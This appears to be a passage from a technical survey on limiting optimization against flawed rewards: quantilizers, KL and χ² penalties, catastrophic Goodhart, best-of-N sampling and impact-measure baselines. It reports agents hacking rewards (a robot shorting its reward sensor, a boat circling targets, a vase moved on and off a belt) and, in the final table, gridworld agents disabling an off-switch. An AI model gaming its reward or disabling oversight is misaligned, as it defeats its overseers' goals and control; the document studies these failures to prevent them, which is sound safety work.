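If γ gives positive probability to an action the trusted policy never takes, no finite M exists and there is no bound, because the trusted policy's average cost could be zero while that action does any amount of harm. The quantilizer still limits how often the harm occurs. If such actions have a total probability of one in a million under γ, then at q = 0.01 the quantilizer takes one of them with probability at most one in 10,000. A small error in γ therefore does limited damage if designers can cap the harm these actions cause,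 but without a cap even a tiny error may be too much.

Leaving good actions out of γ mainly makes the quantilizer less useful, but it also shifts their probability to other actions. If γ omits actions that trusted people take 20% of the time, it must overstate the probability of at least one other action by a factor of 1.25 or more.

Checking γ against records is hard because dangerous actions are rare. If 1,000 recorded human decisions include no disaster, this shows only that the disaster rate is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise a rate of 0.3% to 30%.

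### Single steps and whole plans

The 1/q bound applies to a single choice. If an agent quantilizes each of T steps separately, the density ratios multiply, and a sequence of actions can become up to q^(−T) times as likely as under the base distribution. Even at q = 0.5, this bound is about a million after 20 steps.

The compounding is harmless if the steps don't affect one another and the total harm is the sum of the harm from each step. The expected harm from each step, and therefore the total, is then at most 1/q times what it would be under the base. The danger is harm that depends on how the steps combine. A program that picks each word of a letter from the more persuasive half of ordinary words may never pick a strange word, but 200 such choices could produce a fraudulent letter that hardly anyone would write.

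Quantilizing whole plans brings the factor for the entire sequence back to 1/q. It also gives up most of the improvement. Suppose a task has 100 independent steps, each with a proxy reward spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base, and q is 0.01:

| Method | Average reward per step | Largest density ratio for the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the base | 0.50 | 1 |
| Quantilize the whole plan | about 0.58 | 100 |
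| Quantilize each step | 0.995 | 10²⁰⁰ |

Over 100 steps, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so even the best plan in a hundred is only a little better than an average one. A compromise is to assume that harm depends only on which states the agent visits and adds up over time. We then limit how often the agent is in each state, relative to the trusted policy. A program can compute the best policy under this limit efficiently if the environment is small and fully known.

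### Demonstrations, learned models and uniform choice

The most direct base distribution is a set of recorded human demonstrations. The quantilizer ranks the recordings by proxy reward and copies from the top fraction q, so it has no incentive to act in ways that no one demonstrated. However, a small q leaves few recordings to copy, such as five out of 500 when q = 0.01.

A learned model of people can cover new situations, but as Cohen and colleagues argue, an imitator may give some probability to things people would never do. Quantilizing can also amplify the errors of a very accurate model. If a person would almost certainly do X, the model might give X a probability of 99.9%. With q = 0.01, the total probability of all other actions can rise from 0.1% to 10%, and many of those actions may be the model's own errors.

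A uniform base distribution over actions needs no data about people. One critic argued in 2021 that a quantilizer with this base distribution and q = 2^(−n) earns about as much proxy reward as an optimizer limited to n bits of output, give or take a fixed number of bits. If so, quantilizing adds little to the older idea of restricting an AI system's output.

The argument has to show that a quantilizer and an optimizer over short programs can match each other. Suppose strategies are computer programs and the base distribution chooses their bits by tossing coins. Each n-bit program then has probability 2^(−n), the same as the quantilizer's entire top fraction, so the quantilizer does at least as well as the best n-bit program. To match the quantilizer, the optimizer can use a pseudo-random generator to produce a long list of strategies that look like draws from the base. About one in 2^n of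 them belongs to the top fraction, and its position in the list takes roughly n bits to write down. The optimizer can output that position along with a short program that regenerates the list.

The first step fails for other bases because it requires every short program to be fairly probable. With two buttons, pressing the same one a thousand times is easy to describe but has probability 2^(−1000) under a uniform distribution over button presses. A human base differs even more from the coin-tossing base. Suppose the highest-scoring strategy is harmful and takes 20 bits to describe, and q is 2^(−20), or about one in a million. Under the coin-tossing base, the quantilizer can adopt this strategy every time, just as the optimizer does. Under a human base in which people adopt it once in 10¹² cases, the quantilizer adopts it at most about once in a million.

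The second step works for any base from which the optimizer's program can sample, but it concerns only proxy reward. An optimizer that matches the quantilizer's proxy reward can still do more harm, because it may choose any strategy it can describe in n bits, however unlikely people are to choose it. The fixed number of bits also matters, since allowing 20 more is like dividing q by a million. The argument is a good reason to avoid a uniform base over programs, but a weak objection to quantilizers built on human behaviour.

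A human base distribution γ also helps address the worry that a quantilizer would build a maximizer to do its work. MIRI replies that the quantilizer will rarely delegate in this way if doing so is very unusual under γ. This reply becomes weaker as people hand more of their own work to AI systems, because delegation then becomes ordinary. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or builds other agents.

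### Tests on games and corrupted rewards

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. In each, the proxy reward differed from the true one:

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What a maximizer learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | To stay on the right-hand hill without finishing |
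| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance | To lean forward and fall over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | To trap the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to imitate the fraction q of demonstrations with the highest proxy reward, for q between 0.01 and 0.5. Carey compared them with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning on the proxy reward.

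The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers on all three tasks. On Hopper, q = 0.01 was also substantially better than plain imitation, while larger values of q made little difference. On Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The comparison with imitation was the reverse of what the theory suggested, since the guarantee applied only to Video Pinball.

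The amount of data may explain part of this. The best 1% is about 38 demonstrations on Hopper, nine on Mountain Car and four on Video Pinball, and four games is very little data for a network learning from images. On Hopper, leaning forward was also correlated with better performance among the human players, so choosing by the proxy selected better demonstrations. These experiments are better evidence about whether a proxy is useful within the base distribution than about rare disasters, because 380 games of pinball would probably include few or none.

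*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum score. The paper's quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least t, and stays there. Its base distribution is therefore uniform over states, and its cutoff is a reward threshold t rather than a fraction q.

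Let f be the share of states with corrupt rewards. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful, with at most a share t of states having a true reward below t. At least 1 − t of all states then pass the threshold, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most f/(1 − t). The average true reward is at least:

t · ( 1 − f/(1 − t) )

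The agent's guaranteed reward is largest at t = 1 − √f, where f is the fraction of states that are corrupt, and it equals (1 − √f)² there. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent earns at least about 0.94 out of a possible 1. In Taylor's terms, q is √f, so the 1/q bound limits the probability of a corrupt state to √f, up from f.

A uniform distribution over actions can behave very differently from one over states. Everitt and colleagues describe a case where one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt one. With many actions, a random action almost always leads to the corrupt state, but a random choice between the two states picks it only half the time. Sampling among high-reward policies has the same problem, because many of them may lead to the same corrupt state. Their general version of the quantilizer therefore samples policies that get their reward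 from separate sets of states, but they consider it impractical to run.

They tested the simple version on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, between one and four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs:

| Goal tiles | Q-learning, a standard method | Quantilizer, t = 0.2 | Quantilizer, t = 0.5 | Quantilizer, t = 0.8 |
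|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The quantilizer did better than Q-learning in every case, but its results varied widely between runs. The theorem gives a recommended t of 0.8 and a guaranteed reward of 0.64, which the agent reached only with four goal tiles. The guarantee doesn't strictly apply, since most tiles have a low reward and good states are not plentiful. Even so, the agent's reward of 0.05 with one goal tile is far below the 0.45 it should earn by choosing the goal and the corrupt tile with equal probability.

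### Hidden benefits and lost performance

The 1/q proof assumes that an action is never better than its proxy reward suggests. Suppose two ordinary actions are equally likely under γ, and one has a hidden benefit of 1,000 while the other has a hidden harm of 1,000. The average hidden effect is zero, so γ looks harmless. But if the harmful action has a slightly higher proxy reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always takes it and causes a hidden harm of 1,000 each time. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Such actions could be common if small choices have enormous long-term consequences that a capable system can predict and people can't.

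Carey calculates that if hidden benefits can be as large as b, the guaranteed reward falls by a further (1 − q)b/q, or nine units of reward per unit of possible benefit at q = 0.1. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If hidden costs are limited but benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either exact imitation or full maximization, never from anything between them. One reply is to use quantilizers only for tasks with limited effects. Taylor also suggests a version that restricts the agent's impact only in a chosen domain.

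Quantilizers also give up some performance, especially on tasks where people almost never succeed. If people would find the right action once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to find it reliably, and the bound then allows up to a billion times the harm of the base distribution.

On easier tasks, how much a quantilizer loses depends on how many good solutions score just below the maximum. Everitt and colleagues discuss a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle and hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so they expect that a quantilizer could give up about 20% of the score and choose among many winning strategies.

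### Quantilizing a language model's answers

Best-of-N sampling is close to quantilization. A language model generates N answers, and a reward model selects the one with the highest score. An answer can be selected only if it is among the N draws, so its density ratio is at most N, the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. Best-of-N sampling was already in wide use when LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* was last edited in December 2024, though the page calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

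A quantilizer gets more proxy reward than best-of-n sampling under the same cap on how much either can raise an answer's probability relative to the base model. With a cap of ten times, the best of ten answers ranks on average at about the 91st percentile of the model's answers by proxy reward, while a random answer from the top tenth ranks on average at the 95th.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, arrive at exactly this rule from a regularized objective. Their penalty is zero as long as no answer's density ratio exceeds M, and it then charges for the excess probability:

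maximize over π:  E_π[ r ] − R_max · Σ max( 0, π(y) − M · π_ref(y) )

R_max is the highest possible reward. The best policy is provably π_ref restricted to its top 1/M by reward, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M and the language model as its base. A developer can approximate it by drawing N answers and returning one at random from the best N/M. The result differs from the exact quantilizer by at most 1/N in total variation distance.

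A quantilizer's advantage over best-of-N is that drawing more answers doesn't strengthen the optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that how often best-of-N finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. If a faulty answer gets the top score and the model writes it once in 10,000 tries, the best of 1,000 answers is faulty about 9.5% of the time. Choosing at random from the best 100 of those 1,000 gives the faulty answer 0.1% of the time.

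*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes another approach, best-of-Poisson sampling, which draws a random number of answers and approximates the KL-regularized optimum. It also provides ways to stop before more optimization lowers the true reward. A quantilizer needs a similar choice of M, so Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual method unless developers want to increase N safely.

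The results also bear on the lost performance. The quantilizer's answers scored higher than ordinary answers under the reward model 95% of the time at M = 10 and 99.5% at M = 100, so a mild setting already wins most comparisons. But a win rate does not measure how much better the winning answer is, and a disastrous answer lowers it no more than any other loss. Giving a disastrous answer once in 100 times would lower a quantilizer's win rate by at most one percentage point.

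## What closeness to a good reference guarantees when the reward is wrong

Suppose the reference policy is exactly the trusted policy and only the reward is faulty. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A policy that earns more proxy reward than the reference has gained in V, X or both. Designers want a limit on how much of that gain can come from X. Whether closeness to the reference provides this limit depends on how they measure distance and how often X is large under the reference.

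### Total variation

Total variation distance is the share of probability one has to move to turn one distribution into another. If the error in the reward always lies between 0 and 1, a policy within 0.1 of the reference can raise the average error by at most 0.1. If the error is unbounded, the increase has no limit, because the distance doesn't depend on where the probability goes. Moving a tenth of the probability to something people do every day counts the same as moving it to something they never do.

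Cohen and colleagues prove that when an agent maximizes proxy reward under a total-variation limit, only the actions with the highest expected proxy reward become more likely than under the reference. Moving a unit of probability uses the same amount of the limit whichever actions are involved, so the agent takes probability from the worst actions and gives it all to the best. In the school fundraising example, a limit of 0.1 raises the chance of selling the piano from 5% to 15%. If an unheard-of fraud would raise a million dollars, the agent commits it 10% of the time. A finite KL limit rules out the fraud if the reference gives it zero probability.

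### KL and exponential moments

The KL-regularized objective can never exceed β log Z. Putting X in place of the reward and writing t for 1/β turns this fact into a limit on the error, valid for every positive t:

E_π[X] ≤ KL( π ‖ π_ref ) / t + ln E_ref[ exp(tX) ] / t

The average of exp(tX) is called an exponential moment, and large errors count enormously in it. If X is normally distributed under the reference with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the best choice of t gives:

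E_π[X] ≤ σ · √( 2 · KL )

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same argument to bound the gain in true reward. If V is also normal, a KL divergence of 10 nats allows the error and the true reward each to rise by at most about 4.5 of its own standard deviations.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Suppose the reference has probability p of producing an output with error x, and a policy raises that probability to a. This adds about a·x to the average error and about a·ln(a/p) to the KL divergence. Keeping the KL divergence small can limit the average error only if ln(1/p) grows at least in proportion to x, which means that larger errors must be at least exponentially rarer. This condition fails when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the tail of their distribution shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as it does for financial returns.

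Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, some policies earn as much of it as one likes at a KL divergence as small as one likes. They pick a high threshold t, make all outputs above it more likely by the same factor, and scale the rest down slightly. For example, suppose the reference exceeds an error of t with probability 1/t³, and the policy raises this to 1/t^0.8:

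| Threshold t | Probability under the reference | Probability under the policy | Rise in average error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 15 | 0.002 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | 150 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10¹⁵ | 10⁻⁴⁵ | 10⁻¹² | 1,500 | 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

A language model can represent such a policy because the reward depends only on the finished text and the model can shift each token's probability toward texts whose reward is above the threshold.

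If V is light-tailed, the KL limit still applies to it, so the true reward approaches the reference's level as the divergence shrinks. The policy then has an enormous score but no real gain. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The name overstates the problem a little, since the true reward does not end up below the reference's. For real harm at tiny KL, the losses in V must also be heavy-tailed. The same construction could then make rare disasters more common with almost no increase in KL.

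Training won't necessarily find these policies. With heavy-tailed errors, Z is infinite and the objective has no best policy, so the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the KL divergence will more likely both grow, which would still allow real gains. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target, where a policy may make room for more severe exploits by giving up quality elsewhere.

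Light-tailed errors can give a much better result. Suppose the true reward V and the error X are independent and both normal with variance 1. The optimum multiplies the reference by exp(V/β) and by exp(X/β), which raises each average by 1/β. At β = 0.5, both rise by 2 at a KL divergence of 4, and at β = 0.25, both rise by 4 at a divergence of 16. Half of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward, however weak the penalty. Kwa and colleagues state a general version, in which the average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. This requires tails light enough to keep the normalizing constant Z finite at every β. The paper counts exponential tails as light, but they make Z infinite once β is small enough.

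The theorem also requires the errors to be independent of the true reward; a proxy that is right on average is not enough. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward V is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from outputs of ordinary quality with large positive errors, so selecting more strongly for high scores cannot raise the average true reward above about 1.

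The problem remains when a quantilizer replaces the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that, like a quantilizer, samples from the reference's outputs above a proxy threshold. If the errors are independent of V and have sufficiently heavier tails than V, the average true reward falls back to the reference's as the threshold rises. A very high proxy score then almost certainly results from one huge error.

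### Testing reward models for heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. Starling's distribution on random tokens was ambiguous, but deployed models don't write random tokens.

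They also searched for token sequences that Starling scores unusually highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time and otherwise wrote like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in reward. A policy could gain far more at that divergence by favouring ordinary answers with high scores.

This is fairly good evidence against heavy tails in these two models, though it has limits. A sample of 16,000 texts contains few or no outputs rarer than one in 16,000, and a policy can produce such an output every time at a KL divergence of about 10 nats. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The test also measured rewards rather than errors, and light-tailed rewards only suggest that the errors are light-tailed.

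Developers can rule out heavy tails by bounding the reward, as when a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. But Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding can itself distort the goal. For example, a trading agent with a bounded reward has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Overoptimization with light tails

Experiments had already found true reward falling under strong optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, so that they could measure true reward throughout training. In reinforcement learning it followed a simple curve, with d the square root of the KL divergence and a and b constants fitted to the data:

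true reward = d · ( a − b · ln d )

The curve rises, peaks and then falls. By this formula, true reward returns to its starting level when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. At a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve true reward, so it did no better than stopping an unpenalized run early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO-style training, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of true reward.

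If reward models have light tails, independent errors should not produce this decline. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent and that features that receive undeserved reward also make answers worse.

Aouad and colleagues add the amount of data to the picture. In their model, no policy can gain more than:

σ · √( 2 · min( KL, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward, M is the number of human comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once KL divergence exceeds the logarithm, further divergence cannot raise this limit. Doubling the data raises the useful KL divergence by only about 0.7 nats. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted shape explained 97 to 99% of the variation. The theory treats the rewards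 of different responses as independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside the data. Real reward models do generalize, so the close fit is somewhat surprising.

### The chi-squared bound

A limit on χ² divergence works for many heavy-tailed errors too. Let m be the average error under the reference. The rise in the average error is a sum over outputs, and one can split each term into two factors:

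E_π[X] − m = Σ [ √π_ref · (X − m) ] · [ (π − π_ref) / √π_ref ]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. The squares of the first factor add up to the variance of X under the reference, and those of the second add up to χ². So:

E_π[X] − m ≤ σ · √χ²

The errors need only have a finite variance σ². KL can't give a bound from variance alone, because it grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio. The errors in the catastrophic Goodhart example have a finite variance, but as KL shrinks toward zero down the rows of that table, χ² grows from about 10⁷ to 10¹⁴ to 10²¹.

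Laidlaw and colleagues apply this inequality to their account of reward hacking, in which the proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy and the correlation breaks down under optimization. Let ρ be the correlation, and scale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference. The difference U − ρV then has variance 1 − ρ², and applying the bound to it gives:

gain in V ≥ ( gain in U − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ) / ρ

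With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation at χ² = 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. A proxy gain of 2 at χ² = 16 guarantees nothing, since the formula gives −0.5. Liu and colleagues, who train agents against the worst reward that fits the correlation, derive a sharper value for the worst case:

gain in V ≥ ρ · (gain in U) − √(1 − ρ²) · √( χ² − (gain in U)² )

This raises the two results to 0.8 and −0.48. Both bounds require the policy to stay within the reference's support.

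Designers can check such a bound without knowing the true reward everywhere, but they need to know ρ. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a learned reward's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, ρ is at least 1 − ε. Their bound can also be too cautious. For any ρ below 1, they construct a case where a better policy exists within the reference's support but the bound never rises above zero.

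### Experiments with correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on five tasks, each with its own reference policy. The pandemic agent sets lockdown levels, and its proxy reward leaves out the political cost. The tomato agent earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from which every plant looks watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty weight:

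| Task | Reference policy | Reference's reward | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Imitates a standard model of human drivers | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | Imitates real and hand-written government strategies | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | Imitates a standard insulin controller | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
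| Tomatoes | Trained on true reward, then 10% random actions | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | Fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than its reference. With the χ² penalty, every agent did better.

For the chatbot, χ² was also much easier to tune. It beat the reference at five of the nine weights tried, spanning a hundredfold range, while KL did so at only two. Even at the best KL weight, one run in five hacked its reward, and that run's answers beat the reference's only 12% of the time.

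Laidlaw and colleagues never tried two references on the same task, so the evidence on how the reference affects results comes from comparing tasks. In traffic and insulin, the χ² penalty let the agent close about 85% of the gap between the reference and an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task it closed about 11%, and the best penalty closed only 21%. This may be because good pandemic policies are far from anything in the reference, but the tasks also differ in many other ways.

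The best weights also came from tuning against the true reward, which designers normally can't observe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) chose both the divergence and its weight this way for the reference-based methods it used as comparisons. The results therefore show what a well-tuned penalty can achieve, and designers without the true reward should expect worse results.

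### Visited states and single actions

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost any penalty on action probabilities can fail the way one did in the insulin task, where small changes at each step added up. Suppose a delivery robot has a 1% chance at each step of rolling into a ditch it can't leave, and training raises this to 2%. The KL divergence between its new and old action distributions is only 0.004 nats per step, but over 100 steps the share of time it spends in the ditch rises from 37% to 57%. If both chances are a hundred times smaller and the task is a hundred times longer, the shares stay about the same while the divergence per step falls to 0.00004 nats.

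A penalty averaged over steps can therefore vanish while the harm stays the same size. The total KL divergence over the task is about 0.17 nats in both cases. Limiting this total also limits how far the visited states can drift, but it penalizes harmless differences in the route as well, whereas a penalty on visited states depends only on where the agent ends up.

When a language model writes a single reply, each state is the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it, so penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing states. The two penalties can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because the states they reach also depend on how their environment responds.

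The penalty on states is harder to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate density ratios with a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the reference's. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with this method still visited states the reference never reached, because the discriminator had too little training to detect them. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits.

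### When no penalty weight works

A penalty that prevents hacking may also prevent the improvement that designers want. Suppose the reference earns a proxy reward of 10, the best honest policy earns 14 at a distance of 4 from the reference, and a hack earns 30 at a distance of 6. The honest policy beats the reference only if the penalty weight is below 1, and beats the hack only if the weight is above 8, so no weight makes the honest policy the best of the three.

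Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often a workable weight exists in four small grid worlds, with ten runs in each. They compared three policies (the reference, a hacking policy and one trained on the true reward) using KL and the square root of χ² over visited states and actions. When the policies chose actions at random but favored higher-valued ones, a workable weight existed in every run of one world and in no run of the other three. When the policies took the highest-valued action except for 5% random moves, a workable weight existed in at most 60% of runs in each of three worlds and in no run of the fourth.

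The change in randomness affected all three policies, so it doesn't isolate the reference's effect. But it does mean that a detail as small as how the reference randomizes may determine whether a suitable weight exists. The test is also stricter because it requires the penalized objective to rank the best honest policy first among the three, while Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees only that a policy with a positive value improves on the reference.

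### Guarantees by distance measure

Distances that are more sensitive to rare outputs require weaker assumptions about the reward's errors. A cap on the density ratio, as in a quantilizer, requires only that the average error be finite.

| What designers limit | Guarantee | Condition under the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, at most c | Average error rises by at most c times its range | None on the reference, but the error must be bounded everywhere |
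| KL, at most K | Average error rises by at most σ√(2K) if errors are normal | A finite exponential moment; no support outside the reference's |
| χ², at most C | Average error rises by at most σ√C | Finite variance; no support outside the reference's |
| χ² over visited states and actions | True reward improves if the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − ρ²)χ²), in standard deviations | Correlation ρ between proxy and true reward; no support outside the reference's |
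| Density ratio, at most 1/q | Expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference's | Costs are never negative and have a finite average |
| Divergence of single actions, averaged over steps | None in general for tasks with many steps | Even a good reference does not help |

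## Starting-state, inaction and stepwise-inaction baselines in impact measures

In the insulin task, small changes in an agent's actions added up to a large change in the patients' health. An impact measure penalizes such a result directly, by subtracting λ · d(s_t, b_t) from the agent's reward at each time t, where d is the deviation of the actual state s_t from the baseline state b_t. Most research has used one of three rules for b_t:

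| Baseline | Baseline state b_t |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The state in which the agent began, s_0 |
| Inaction | The state at time t if the agent had taken the no-op at every step from the start |
| Stepwise inaction | The state at time t if the agent had acted as it did until time t − 1 and then taken the no-op instead of its last action |

Suppose a robot has been tidying a kitchen for an hour while a family cooks. An impact measure compares the current kitchen with a baseline. The starting-state baseline is the kitchen as it was an hour ago. The inaction baseline is the kitchen as it would be now if the robot had stood still while the family cooked. The stepwise-inaction baseline is the kitchen as it would be now if the robot had skipped only its latest movement.

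An older definition of inaction assumes that nobody ever switched the agent on. Lindner and colleagues note that this differs slightly from a sequence of no-ops, because an idle robot can still affect what people around it do.

### How the experiments measure deviation

The main experiments use three deviation measures, all based on what the agent could still achieve from a given state. Unreachability is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state from the actual state. Reachability is γ^N, where N is the number of steps on the quickest route and γ is a discount factor just below 1. If there is no route, reachability is 0. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90. Without discounting, every state the agent can certainly reach has a reachability of 1.

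Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, is the average loss of reachability over all states s:

d(s_t, b_t) = average over s of max( R(b_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0 )

R(x; s) is the reachability of s from x. Two vases give four states, depending on which are intact. If both are intact in the baseline, breaking one puts two of the four states out of reach, so the undiscounted penalty is 0.5, and breaking both puts three out of reach, which raises the penalty to 0.75. Unreachability is 1 whether one vase is broken or both are.

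*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) presents attainable utility preservation (AUP), which uses a set of auxiliary reward functions in place of states. For each function, AUP compares the most reward the agent could earn from the actual state with the most it could earn from the baseline state, and penalizes any difference, whether a gain or a loss. The auxiliary reward functions can be random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects.

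### Interference

Interference means stopping a change that the agent did not cause. To test for it, Krakovna and colleagues built a small sushi restaurant environment in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a diner, who eats it. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. The dish is uneaten in the starting state, and once the diner eats it, states with an uneaten dish become unreachable. The agent can therefore lower its penalty under the starting-state baseline by knocking the dish off the belt. Under either inaction baseline, the diner also eats the dish in the baseline state, so the agent gains nothing by interfering.

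Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a definition in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They set the task reward to zero, so the agent earns only the part of its reward that concerns side effects. If any policy then earns more than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

Their own proposal, which rewards an agent for its ability to carry out possible future tasks, shows why a baseline is necessary. A simplified version of the restaurant has two states, dish uneaten and dish eaten, and either may be the goal of a future task. With γ = 0.99, the average reachability is (1 + 0.99)/2 = 0.995 while the dish is uneaten and 0.5 afterwards, so without a baseline the agent has an incentive to keep the dish from the diner.

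The remedy is to give credit for a future task only to the extent that an imaginary agent that had done nothing could also complete it. In a deterministic environment, this means using the smaller of the two agents' reachability values for each task. Keeping the dish is now worth (0 + 0.99)/2 = 0.495, and letting the diner eat is worth 0.5. The paper proves that, in deterministic environments, no policy can score higher than the baseline policy on this measure.

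Random events complicate the comparison. If a person comes in to eat the sushi on one day in ten, the agent should give up the dish on that day and avoid destroying it on the other nine. An average over all ten days fits neither case. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, Krakovna said that a simulator can use the same random events in both worlds, but it is unclear how to do this in the real world.

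### The vase on the conveyor belt

An agent is offsetting when it undoes an effect of its own earlier actions. In the standard example, a vase rides on a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a single reward for taking the vase off the belt and should then leave it alone.

Under the starting-state baseline, the agent does so. The vase is intact in the starting state, and breaking it would raise the penalty.

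Under the inaction baseline, nobody rescues the vase, so it breaks, and from then on an intact vase counts as a deviation. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps, the rescue earns a reward of 50, and the agent loses 1 for every step on which its vase is intact and the baseline's is broken. If the baseline's vase breaks after step 5, an agent that rescues the vase and leaves it intact loses 15 and ends with 35. An agent that rescues the vase and then puts it back, so that it breaks after step 8, loses 3 and ends with 47. Changing the penalty weight λ cannot reverse this order, because it multiplies both penalties by the same factor.

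Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty for the rescue only once, on the step that earns the reward of 50. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe in both worlds, so standing still incurs no penalty and the agent has no reason to put the vase back.

The reward in this example is itself flawed, because the agent gets it for rescuing the vase, not for the vase being intact. Krakovna told AXRP that in an early version, the agent moved the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward repeatedly. The fix was to make a second rescue physically impossible. Krakovna now thinks the reward was poorly designed and is less enthusiastic about the test.

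### Which baseline fails where

Both research groups tested the baselines in gridworlds, which are small environments made of square tiles. In this table, the results from Krakovna and colleagues are for relative reachability and attainable utility, and those from Turner and colleagues are for AUP with only the baseline changed.

| What the agent should avoid | Tested by | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
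|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a dish from a diner | Krakovna and colleagues | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Turner and colleagues | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Putting the rescued vase back | Krakovna and colleagues | Passes | Fails in most versions | Passes |
| Putting the rescued vase back | Turner and colleagues | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Pushing a box into a corner | Both | Passes | Passes | Passes |
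| Bumping into a person | Turner and colleagues | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling an off-switch | Krakovna and colleagues | Passes | Passes only if gains count | Not tested |
| Disabling an off-switch | Turner and colleagues | Fails | Passes | Passes |

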